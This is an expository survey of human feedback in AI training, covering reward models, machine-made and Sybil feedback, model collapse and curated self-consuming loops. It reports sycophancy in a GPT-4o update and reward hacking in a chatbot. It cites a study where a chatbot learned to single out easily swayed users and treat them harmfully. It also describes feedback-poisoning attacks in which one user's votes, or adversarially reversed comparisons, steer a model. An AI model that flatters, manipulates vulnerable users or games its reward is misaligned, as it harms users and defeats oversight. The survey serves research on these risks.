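# Trusted Human Feedback for AI Systems and the Risk of Synthetic Feedback Loops

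## What is a trusted human signal, and where do AI systems use one?

Human feedback means the ratings, votes, choices, corrections and other behaviour of people that developers use to train or steer an AI system. A trusted human signal is feedback that comes, to a stated degree of confidence, from distinct people giving their own judgement. For a long time, developers could leave that condition unstated because little besides a person could respond sensibly to a paragraph of text, but language models now can too.

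ChatGPT shows the basic loop. Some users rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI turns these ratings into a reward, a number the model is trained to increase, and then releases the updated model, whose answers users can rate again. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, whose training included an extra reward based on these ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), thumbs data can favour agreeable answers, and the extra reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. A small trial before release did not reveal the problem because the users in it seemed to like the model.

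Online feedback is feedback that a developer collects from a system in use and puts back into its training or ranking. The user giving it need not be a person. A script can press a rating button, and an AI agent running errands for someone can rate an answer or type a complaint that the developer's software counts as dissatisfaction. Machine-made feedback is feedback produced wholly or mainly by an AI system or script, and the machine share, φ, is its fraction of all feedback. When earlier models supply this feedback, the process starts to resemble training a model on its own output, which can lead to model collapse, a loss of rare cases, diversity or accuracy over successive rounds. Small quantities of feedback can matter too. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed, in experiments on models with 7 billion parameters, that one ordinary user's votes can change what a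 feedback-trained model tells everyone.

### From comparisons to a changed model

Developers first collected human feedback as comparisons and added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings later. In a comparison, a developer takes a language model that can already write, has it produce two or more answers to the same prompt, and asks raters which they prefer. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and found that nearly all projects used crowdworkers, often from marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

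The comparisons then train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 gives 88%.

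The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. If the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen over B, a vote for A widens the gap between their scores in proportion to 0.27, the remaining probability, while a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. The surprising vote therefore moves the scores almost three times as far as the expected one, and the formula has no term for who cast it.

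Labels may come from annotators, experts, AI systems or automatic checkers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, stresses that the choice of source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. The reward model's score is a proxy, and the data determine it only for the kinds of answers that raters compared.

Comparisons made entirely by humans are also noisy. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a Meta team that builds social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger had three annotators judge how engaging the replies in each pair were. Reward models trained on these judgements matched a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time. When all three annotators agreed, the models matched their verdict 71 to 73% of the time. Disagreement among raters is therefore poor evidence that some of them are machines.

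In the last stage, the developer uses the reward model to train the original model. The original model writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer updates the original model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes this method and a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

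If the optimisation goes too far, the score stops tracking what people want. This is called reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Nie and colleagues saw a version of this with their twelfth model. A reward model trained on user traffic put the twelfth model's win rate at 70.7%, while engagement among real users fell. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

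### Buttons, edits and complaints

Explicit signals, such as a thumbs up or down, a vote or a side-by-side comparison, are judgments that users give intentionally. Implicit signals are behaviour that a developer interprets as a judgment, such as a programmer keeping or deleting a suggested edit, or a user asking the same thing again. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether water is wet, wants a one-word answer, and has to write back "I said YES or NO only."

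Explicit signals are scarce. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant for signs of displeasure and found 65 presses of the dislike button, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. In an archive of over a million ChatGPT conversations, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classed only 1.25% of user messages as positive feedback, and 26.5% as renewed attempts that told the model something about what the user wanted.

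Some developers use implicit human feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor trains on whether users keep its model's edits and whether they complain. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) explores mouse movement and gaze.

It can be hard to tell what a user's behaviour meant. Someone who shares an answer may admire it or may be mocking it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has corrected the answer only for themselves. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the recipe example and uses a model to classify real users' critical feedback. The model classified a little under half of it as feedback that should apply to everyone asking the same question.

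Feedback buttons also give a distorted signal. Nie and colleagues noticed that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so a model trained to get more thumbs-up learns to produce pleasantries. They kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward and used predicted user reactions only to help choose training examples.

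A machine can also produce implicit signals without anyone intending to deceive. An agent that automatically resends a failed request leaves much the same record as an annoyed person repeating one, and repeated requests were by far the most common negative signal in Hong and colleagues' sample.

### Votes that coordinate

In all these cases, feedback is training input, meaning it changes a model's parameters and therefore its later answers. Votes and reputations can also serve as coordination input, which several systems use to decide what to trust, show or do next without changing any model's parameters.

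Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, uses the same human ratings to select notes and to train AI writers. People propose notes, and since September 2025 AI systems have done so too. Human contributors rate the proposals, and an open algorithm publishes a note when raters who normally disagree find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues had argued for this arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), proposing that people remain the final judges and that their ratings also train the AI writers.

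*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how Community Notes uses human feedback as both coordination input and training input. For coordination, ratings determine which notes appear and how many notes each AI writer may post. A writer's hit rate is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes that count. A writer may post 50 notes a day at a hit rate of 10%, and 500 at 20%. For training, data on what people previously found helpful went into a custom version of the Grok model that drafts notes. In June 2026 the largest AI writer, which the Community Notes team runs itself, supplied 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that contributors voted through. In a variant called Collaborative Notes, contributors can also send the AI suggestions for revising its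 draft, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

False votes would do different damage in the two roles. A note needs only about ten ratings to qualify as helpful, so a few dishonest accounts could have an immediate effect, although a single bloc would be less effective because the ratings must show agreement across viewpoints. An operator who finds such votes can delete them and recompute the ranking, but a model trained on them remains affected until the developer retrains or withdraws it.

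### Kinds of machine-made feedback

AI feedback is machine-made feedback that a developer uses knowingly and openly in training. Kirk and colleagues describe a well-known form in which people write a set of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge answers. Jin and colleagues instead simulated users who pointed out errors in mathematics solutions. Human annotators had already marked the wrong steps, so the simulated users could point to real errors. Training on the resulting corrections raised a model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

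Other kinds of signal pass for human feedback. A paid rater can paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer, so a real person holds the account but a model generated the opinion. When an autonomous agent poses as a person, no human makes the individual reaction. One operator can also run many accounts by hand, with scripts or with agents. Gaining influence by posing as many separate participants is called a Sybil attack.

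Holding several accounts is not suspicious in itself. Miller and colleagues say openly that their AI writer uses more than one, partly to test new features, and X labels AI-written notes for raters. Those accounts only propose notes, and using the same number of extra accounts to rate notes would be more concerning.

An agent may also act openly for its user, for example by posting a review the user requested. Such feedback is not clearly human or machine, and how to classify it depends on what one wanted from a human.

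### Four things "trusted" can mean

People who ask for trusted feedback may want any of four properties, and a system can secure one without the others. The first is that a human being actually encountered the output and reacted to it. The second is that each person counts once, so having more accounts gives no one more weight. Personhood credentials, which are digital proofs that the holder is a real and distinct person, are meant to ensure this without revealing who the person is. The third is that the person formed the judgement themselves rather than relaying a model's. The fourth is that the person knew enough to judge and reported what they thought.

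| Machine-made feedback | A person is present | Each person counts once | The judgement is their own | Informed and honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared AI feedback | No | Does not apply | No | Open about its source; accuracy depends on the model |
| A person pasting in a model's answer | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps informed; dishonest about whose view it is |
| An autonomous agent posing as a person | No | No, it adds a voter who does not exist | No | Perhaps accurate; dishonest about its source |
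| One operator with many accounts | Perhaps one | No | At most one person's | Dishonest about the number of people |
| An agent openly acting for its user | Only at one remove | Yes, if the system ties it to one user | Only if the user made the choice | Depends on what the user knew |

Pasting is hard to catch through verification because the rater passes any identity check and only afterwards submits a judgement that isn't their own. With an open agent, whose judgement the vote reflects depends largely on the user's instruction. The vote is still the user's if they picked the rating and the agent only submitted it, but if the agent formed the opinion, the vote records the agent's judgement under the user's name.

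Being informed and honest differs from the other properties because people can give uninformed or dishonest feedback without any machine involved. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI attributes the problem partly to what users liked and mentions no fake accounts, so proof that every thumbs-up came from a different person would not have helped.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) isolated the "informed" part. The study retrained a small model every night on the attempts that users appeared to approve. In one experiment, simulated customers could see their conversation with the service agent but not the company's database, so they could not tell whether the agent had done what they asked. Software interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Because the customers were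 simulated, the figure does not show how often real people thank an agent that has failed. However, real people also cannot convey information they do not have through their reactions.

Even a few poor judges can lead a model to learn harmful behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports experiments in which only 2% of simulated users were easily swayed. The chatbot learned to identify those users and treat them harmfully, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. If they had been real, they would all have passed a check for being distinct people.

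## What happens when models train on their own output?

In self-consuming training, developers train successive models on data that earlier models produced. The data are usually text or images, not ratings, and no user needs to take part. Researchers understand this synthetic loop better than any other and have worked out in some detail when it leads to model collapse.

### The simplest case

Model collapse does not require a neural network. Suppose we draw n numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve. We then fit a new normal distribution to those numbers by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make them most probable. We draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat.

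The fitted variance is the average squared distance between the numbers and their own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the sample, wherever the sample happens to fall, so the distances come out a little shorter than distances from the true mean would. On average the fitted variance is (n − 1)/n of the variance of the curve that produced the numbers, and every round applies the factor again:

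$$E[\sigma_t^2] = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With n = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds the average variance left is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A typical run ends with only about 13%. The average is higher because it includes a few runs in which the variance happens to grow.

The standard statistical correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the average variance constant, but the loop still collapses. This is because the random changes in each round multiply, which tends to shrink the variance over time. For example, a variance that rises by 50% in one round and falls by 50% in the next ends at 75% of its starting value. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that with a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, even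 with the corrected formula.

Rare cases disappear first. When 37% of the variance is left, the standard deviation is about 60% of its original value. If the centre of the curve has not moved, values more than one original standard deviation from it fall from 32% of draws to about 10%, which makes them three times rarer. Values more than three original standard deviations away fall from 1 in 370 draws to about 1 in 1.4 million, which makes them almost four thousand times rarer.

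When a model chooses among separate options, such as answers to a question, the loss is more abrupt. Suppose 1% of people answer in some unusual way, and the next model learns from 100 answers. The chance that the sample contains no such answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, again 37%. A model that copies the observed frequencies will then never give that answer, and no later round can bring it back. An answer that 10% of people give has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of vanishing in the same round. If the loop runs long enough, only one answer remains, and Shumailov and colleagues show that each answer's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

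### Collapse in language models

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a paper in *Nature*. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

In their main experiment, the researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the results. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained without any real text,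 did worse, although they kept part of what the first had learned. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, performance declined only slightly.

More of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the original model would have assigned a very high probability, but some of it was text the original model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

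The experiment used a small model and few rounds. It generated text by beam search, which favors likely continuations more than ordinary sampling does. Beam search produces less unusual text even without a loop, so some of the loss may come from this method rather than from the loop.

Average error can also hide how a loop affects particular groups. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on human-written professional biographies, and then for five rounds on its own continuations of their opening words. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but one score of social bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. A measure of how unequally the model recognised the professions of men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When the researchers generated the biographies differently, this measure rose and then fell back to 13.5, so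 the size of the effect depends on the method. The better perplexity is weak evidence that the model improved, because the researchers computed it on each round's own training text, which had presumably become easier to predict. Over the same rounds, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32%.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In most of these experiments, each round's synthetic data replaced the data from the round before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that old text stays online as new text is added, so a developer who collects data again gets both.

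Researchers trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, error on held-out stories rose from round to round, and it rose faster when the models sampled more conservatively. When the researchers kept the original stories and added each model's output to them, error stayed level or fell. Models that generate the shapes of molecules behaved similarly. With models that generate faces, keeping the earlier data slowed the damage but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the images.

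Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship between d input features and an outcome. Each round relabels the same T inputs with the latest model's predictions plus random noise of variance σ². Under replacement, the noise from every round stays in the model at full strength, and the error after n rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

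Under accumulation, the batch that arrives in round i makes up only 1/i of the pile. Its noise therefore moves the fit by 1/i as much, and contributes 1/i² as much to the squared error:

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many rounds follow. Accumulation also gives later models more training data, but the extra data alone does not explain why the error stays bounded. If a developer discards the real data and increases the size of each synthetic batch in proportion to the round number, the error still grows without limit, though slowly. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

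| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic batch | 10 | 100 |
| Only the newest synthetic batch, in growing sizes | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and every synthetic batch | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The same amount of data, all of it real | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The last row shows that the success is modest. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the developer has 100 times as much data as at the start but a somewhat worse model. The same amount of real data would have cut the error to a hundredth of its starting value. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) found the same factor of π²/6 for the simpler task of estimating an average, and noted that such a developer would do better to use only the first batch.

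Other theorems establish when the guarantee holds. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that maximum likelihood estimation with accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the fraction of real data shrinks towards zero, provided the models meet some standard assumptions. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even if the original data stays in the training set.

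A developer with no real data after the first round can also slow the loss by drawing more synthetic data each round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calculates how quickly the samples must grow, and harder estimation problems need faster growth. In the bell curve example, a round with a sample of n numbers loses 1/n of the variance on average. If round t uses 100t² numbers, the losses add up to less than 2% over infinitely many rounds, but the hundredth round needs a million numbers.

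### When more data stops helping

Accumulation keeps the error from exploding, but developers collect more data because they want the error to fall. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens to that improvement when a fixed fraction of the training data is synthetic. They too analysed linear regression. If s is the synthetic share, the error on real data is approximately

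$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + s^2c^2$$

Here n is the total number of examples and c² measures how far the synthetic labels are from the real ones on average. More data reduces the first term, which is ordinary sampling error, but not the second, which doesn't contain n. If a share s of the labels comes from a rule that differs from the true one by c, the fitted rule falls between the two, s × c away from the true one, so its squared error is s²c².

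When σ² = 1, c² = 1 and there are 100 features, 10% synthetic data gives an error floor of 0.01, and sampling error falls to that level at 10,000 examples. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001, which sampling error reaches at a million examples. In either case, a hundred times more data beyond that point would not halve the total error.

Dohmatob and colleagues write that as little as 1% synthetic data can lead to collapse. Their formula supports this, but the damage grows with the square of the synthetic share, so 1% does a hundredth of the damage that 10% does. Damage that small matters mainly to developers with enough data to have removed almost every other source of error, such as the companies training the largest models. The researchers also tested a 124-million-parameter language model on simple stories. Mixing in good synthetic stories slowed the improvement from extra data.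 They expected the improvement to plateau eventually, but did not observe a plateau in that experiment.

This result seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without limit, so a model whose error levels off has avoided collapse by their definition. Dohmatob and colleagues call the same outcome strong collapse.

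Giving synthetic examples less weight does not remove the floor unless the weight goes to zero, but changing the order of training might. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found the same floor under stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that developers use to train neural networks, when each step draws on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic examples. A two-stage training schedule eliminated the floor. Developers have to know which examples are real to follow such a schedule.

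### Fresh real data in every round

In the calculations so far, real data either arrived once, at the start, or made up a fixed part of a single training run. On the internet, people keep writing. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, modelled a loop in which each round adds new real data and new synthetic data to everything collected before. They proved that the model then converges to the true distribution at any constant real share r above zero. After t rounds, its distance from the truth is at most on the order of

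$$t^{-\min(p,\,r)}$$

with an extra logarithmic factor when p and r are equal. The exponent p describes how fast the same kind of model learns from clean data. If p is 0.5, any real share above one half gives the full speed of clean data, and halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds. With a real share of 10% it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. This is an upper limit on the error, so a loop may do better, although in the group's simulations the measured speeds were broadly in line with the formula.

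Wang and colleagues also trained a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real data, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. With 10% real data in each round, its output stayed varied and its predictions of unseen articles kept improving. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because standard language model training does not satisfy its assumptions.

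Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi reduced the share of real data much further in *Lost in Retraining* (2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026). They studied exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the normal and Poisson distributions and the Ising model of magnets. These models always collapse when they are trained by maximum likelihood on only their own output. A single data point from outside can prevent this, even as the number of self-generated points in each round grows without limit, but a new one is needed every round.

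One outside point per round can matter even among a million self-generated points, because its effect accumulates while random errors partly cancel. If a round contains M self-generated points, their random error shifts the model by about 1/√M, in a different direction each time. The outside point pulls the model by only about 1/M, but always towards the outside source. Over M rounds, the random shifts and the pulls each add up to about 1.

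A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. The long-run formula that Jangjoo and colleagues derive implies that, when only the mean of a normal distribution is unknown, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true value as widely as an average of two real observations would. After a thousand rounds, the estimate is still about that imprecise, although the loop has received a thousand real data points.

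King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reported that one data point had prevented collapse "in all cases". The paper qualifies this, stating that the benefit depends on the model and the outside source. Regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme parameter values, prevented collapse in the Ising model but failed in another of the paper's examples, where only outside data helped. The university adds that the team has some evidence for a simple type of neural network and still hopes to test larger ones.

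### When nobody knows which data are real

Developers often cannot separate real from synthetic text. According to *Language Generation with Replay*, they respond with data cleaning, watermarks and policies on synthetic data, or they ignore the problem. Amin and colleagues at Google Research asked what a learner can achieve if every round mixes real and synthetic examples without labeling which is which.

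One study examined classification, in which a model learns to attach one of two labels to each case. The standard method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all the data so far, but this can make some errors permanent. If a case is so rare that the first sample misses it, the first model has to guess its label and may guess wrong. If it does, later examples of the case carry a mix of correct labels and the model's wrong ones, and the learner goes with the majority. When more than half of the labels come from earlier models, the correct ones may never catch up. With a synthetic share of 60%, the probability that wrong labels lead from the start and stay ahead forever is 20%, and with a share of 90% it is 80%. This permanent error may be tiny overall because the case is rare.

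This is compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, in which any share of real data is enough. Their learner can reproduce a mixture, so if 10% of the new data are correct, the model still gives the correct answer some of the time, and the next round can build on that. A classifier must choose one label, so a minority of correct labels does not appear in its output.

Amin and colleagues found better methods. One is to occasionally release a model that labels at random, so that the synthetic labels from that round are noise and cannot favour the old mistake. A faster method compares every new label with the one the previous model would have given. If the two differ, the new label must be real, and the learner can collect these disagreements to find where the model is wrong. In theory this works at any synthetic share below 100%. It requires that real labels are always correct, that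 the developer knows the synthetic share, and that all synthetic labels come from the developer's own earlier models, since labels from a competitor's chatbot would look like human corrections.

Gezici and Giannotti (2026), in *Learning by Surprise*, also avoid identifying the author of a text by selecting the documents that are hardest for a model to predict. They report that this reduces collapse in several families of language models. Another option is to filter examples with a checker that tests whether they are correct, which concerns the quality of feedback more than its origin.

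### What the theorems mean by real data

In these results, "real" data are data from the distribution the model is supposed to match, whether or not a person wrote them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as their original data, and another language model wrote the stories in Dohmatob and colleagues' experiment. Both groups could treat machine-written text as real because their models were meant to imitate it.

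Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any training data that deviate from the real distribution, so consistently off-target human answers would create the same floor as machine output. Wang and colleagues prove that if the real data keep the same bias in every round, the model converges to the biased distribution as reliably as it would have converged to the true one. If the bias fades over time, the model can recover, at a speed that depends on how quickly the bias fades. A steady supply of human data therefore protects against collapse but does not correct bias in the data. The thumbs-up ratings behind the flattering version of GPT-4o were a steady supply of biased human data.

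None of the theorems describes a loop of biased feedback, however. Most assume that a model's output enters the next training set unfiltered, whereas people who rate or choose between outputs decide which ones shape the next model. The work on regression and classification comes closer, because the machine labels cases it did not write. But those cases come from a fixed source, while a chatbot's users rate the chatbot's own answers, so changing the model changes what they rate. Training on feedback also goes beyond imitation and leaves room for reward hacking, which can turn a small error in the ratings into a large one in the model's behaviour. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering of generated data to future work, and two years later Wang and colleagues still listed human feedback and reward models among the things their theory does not cover.

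## What changes when the feedback itself is machine-made?

Image generators often offer several pictures for each prompt and let the user pick one. Midjourney shows four, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge. A model trained on that dataset learns only from machine-made pictures that somebody liked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out where such a loop ends if every new model trains on what users picked from the last one.

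### Sincere choices already narrow the output

In each round the model offers K candidates and a user picks one, following the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two candidates to K. Let w(x) stand for e^r(x), the weight of output x. The chance that a user picks a candidate is then its weight divided by the total weight of everything on offer. If K is large, the share of x in the model's output changes by a simple rule:

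$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{w(x)}{\bar w_t}$$

Here w̄ is the average weight of the model's current outputs. Outputs with above-average weight become a larger share of the total, which raises the average, so fewer outputs are above it in the next round.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average weight rises to the highest value among the outputs the first model can produce, and that the variance of the weights falls to zero. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to this variance, so it shrinks as the loop eliminates differences in weight. The final model produces only the outputs with the highest weight, in the same relative proportions as the first model did.

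Suppose people give answer A three times the weight of answer B, so that A wins 75% of direct comparisons. If the model starts with equal shares, A's share rises to 75% after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three. After ten rounds, B makes up about one output in 59,000, although people would still prefer it in a quarter of direct comparisons. B nearly disappears because A is more popular, even though every vote was honest, whereas in model collapse rare outputs disappear by chance.

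With many candidates, t rounds of picking and retraining produce the same model as one run of ordinary feedback training with a reward and a penalty of strength 1/t for drifting from the starting model. Each further round therefore has the same effect as weakening that penalty.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round their model generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed an airplane, the model was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded pictures for how confident the classifier was, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares drifted further apart. When two thirds of the training pictures were real, the shares stayed roughly even,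 and the average reward rose before levelling off.

### When some selectors want something else

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction φ of the selectors follow a different reward. They had in mind malicious users hired by a competitor, but the mathematics needs only a second group with its own taste, so φ can equally stand for the machine share. If v(x) is the weight that machines give to output x, the update for many candidates becomes:

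$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\varphi)\,\frac{w(x)}{\bar w_t} + \varphi\,\frac{v(x)}{\bar v_t}\right]$$

Wei and Zhang then asked whether people still get more of what they like. They derived bounds for any number of candidates, and with many candidates their update gives the change exactly:

$$\bar w_{t+1} - \bar w_t = (1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w_t} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,v)}{\bar v_t}$$

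The first term is the gain from people's own choices, and it is never negative. The second depends on the covariance between the two sets of weights, which is positive if machine and human preferences tend to agree. The average cannot fall if the covariance is zero or positive, whatever the machine share, but it falls if the covariance is negative and the second term is larger in size than the first.

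Adding real data does not restore the guarantee. Wei and Zhang show that a loop with a constant share of real data keeps people at least as satisfied as the real data would if the covariance is positive in every round. If the covariance is negative, the guaranteed level drops below that of the real data. Real data pull the model towards what they contain, which may not be what users prefer.

In the researchers' CIFAR-10 experiments, simulated users preferred the ten classes in their standard order, from airplanes and automobiles down to horses, ships and trucks. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on the 25,000 that survived selection. When the users chose sincerely, airplanes took a growing share. When the researchers reversed 20% of the comparisons, selected to do damage, the model produced mostly horses, ships and trucks, and the average reward kept falling.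 Mixing in real pictures, which are evenly divided among the classes, made the shares more even but did not restore the preference for airplanes.

Picture quality did not noticeably decline over these rounds, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the change. The 20% figure describes an attack, not a danger level for ordinary machine raters. When the researchers instead reversed 20% of comparisons at random, the model still made a reasonable number of airplanes and automobiles. Its average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs.

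### Two answers and a growing machine share

Wei and Zhang's update is simple enough to work through by hand. As an illustration, take the same two answers, with people weighting A to B as 3 to 1 and machines weighting them as 1 to 3. If p is A's current share, the next share is

$$p' = p\left[\frac{3(1-\varphi)}{1+2p} + \frac{\varphi}{3-2p}\right]$$

Setting p' equal to p gives three possible resting points: all A, all B, and a mixture in which A's share is 1.5 − 2φ. The mixture exists only if φ is between 0.25 and 0.75. Below 0.25 the model converges to all A, and above 0.75 to all B.

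The threshold depends on what happens when B is almost gone. In each round, people's choices alone would then cut B's share to a third, while machines' choices alone would triple it. When machines make a fraction φ of the choices, B's share is multiplied by (1 − φ)/3 + 3φ, which exceeds 1 once φ passes one quarter. Below that threshold, machines' choices still slow the loop. At φ = 0.2, a rare B loses 13% of its share per round, compared with two thirds when only people choose.

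Above the threshold, A's share of the output falls by two percentage points for every additional percentage point of machine feedback. It settles at 90% when φ = 0.3, 70% when φ = 0.4, and 50% when φ = 0.5. At 0.4, people still give most of the feedback, but 30% of the output is an answer that human feedback alone would have eliminated.

These thresholds depend on the number of candidates and the strength of the preferences in the example. If users choose among four candidates, as on Midjourney, the mixed range shrinks to between 37.5% and 62.5%. With two candidates, there is no mixed range, and the larger group's preference prevails completely. If machines weight B over A by 9 to 1 and there are many candidates, B survives once machines supply about 8% of the feedback.

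Machine feedback has the most influence when people have no preference. If people give A and B the same weight, their choices don't change the shares of A and B, and any amount of machine feedback eventually moves the model to the option the machine feedback favours. Small, consistent preferences in machine feedback therefore matter most for features that people hardly notice, such as a favourite phrase or a way of ordering paragraphs.

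Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that, without reference data, a small systematic change in the reward can completely change the end state. Including fixed reference data in every round can prevent this. For choices among K candidates, their guarantee requires reference data to make up more than (K − 1)/K of the training data, or more than half for pairs and more than three quarters for choices among four. A smaller share may also work, but the theorem does not cover it.

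Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied the mixed range more generally in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* and saw it as good news. They had two groups with different tastes take turns choosing, in random order, and proved that, under certain conditions, the model keeps producing what each group likes. As the tastes move apart, each group's share of the output approaches its share of the choices. In the two-answer example, the machines' answer makes up 10% of the output when φ = 0.3 and the weights are 3 to 1. It would make up close to 30% if each group cared only for its own answer.

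Falahati and colleagues want minority tastes to survive, and their result supports that hope if both groups are people. But the same equations would preserve a bot operator's taste equally well. A developer who wants to protect the minority and remove the bots has to know who cast each vote.

### Noise, bias and agreement

If the machines in the example instead vote at random, regardless of the answers, A wins at any machine share below 100%, but more slowly. At φ = 0.9, B still loses about 7% of its share each round when it is rare.

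The same difference appears when a developer simply counts votes. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time. If half the votes are coin flips, A's share falls to 62.5%, and the developer needs roughly four times as many votes to establish the preference with the same confidence. If half the votes instead come from machines that prefer B 75% of the time, the vote splits evenly, and the developer can't learn what people want by collecting more votes from the same mixture.

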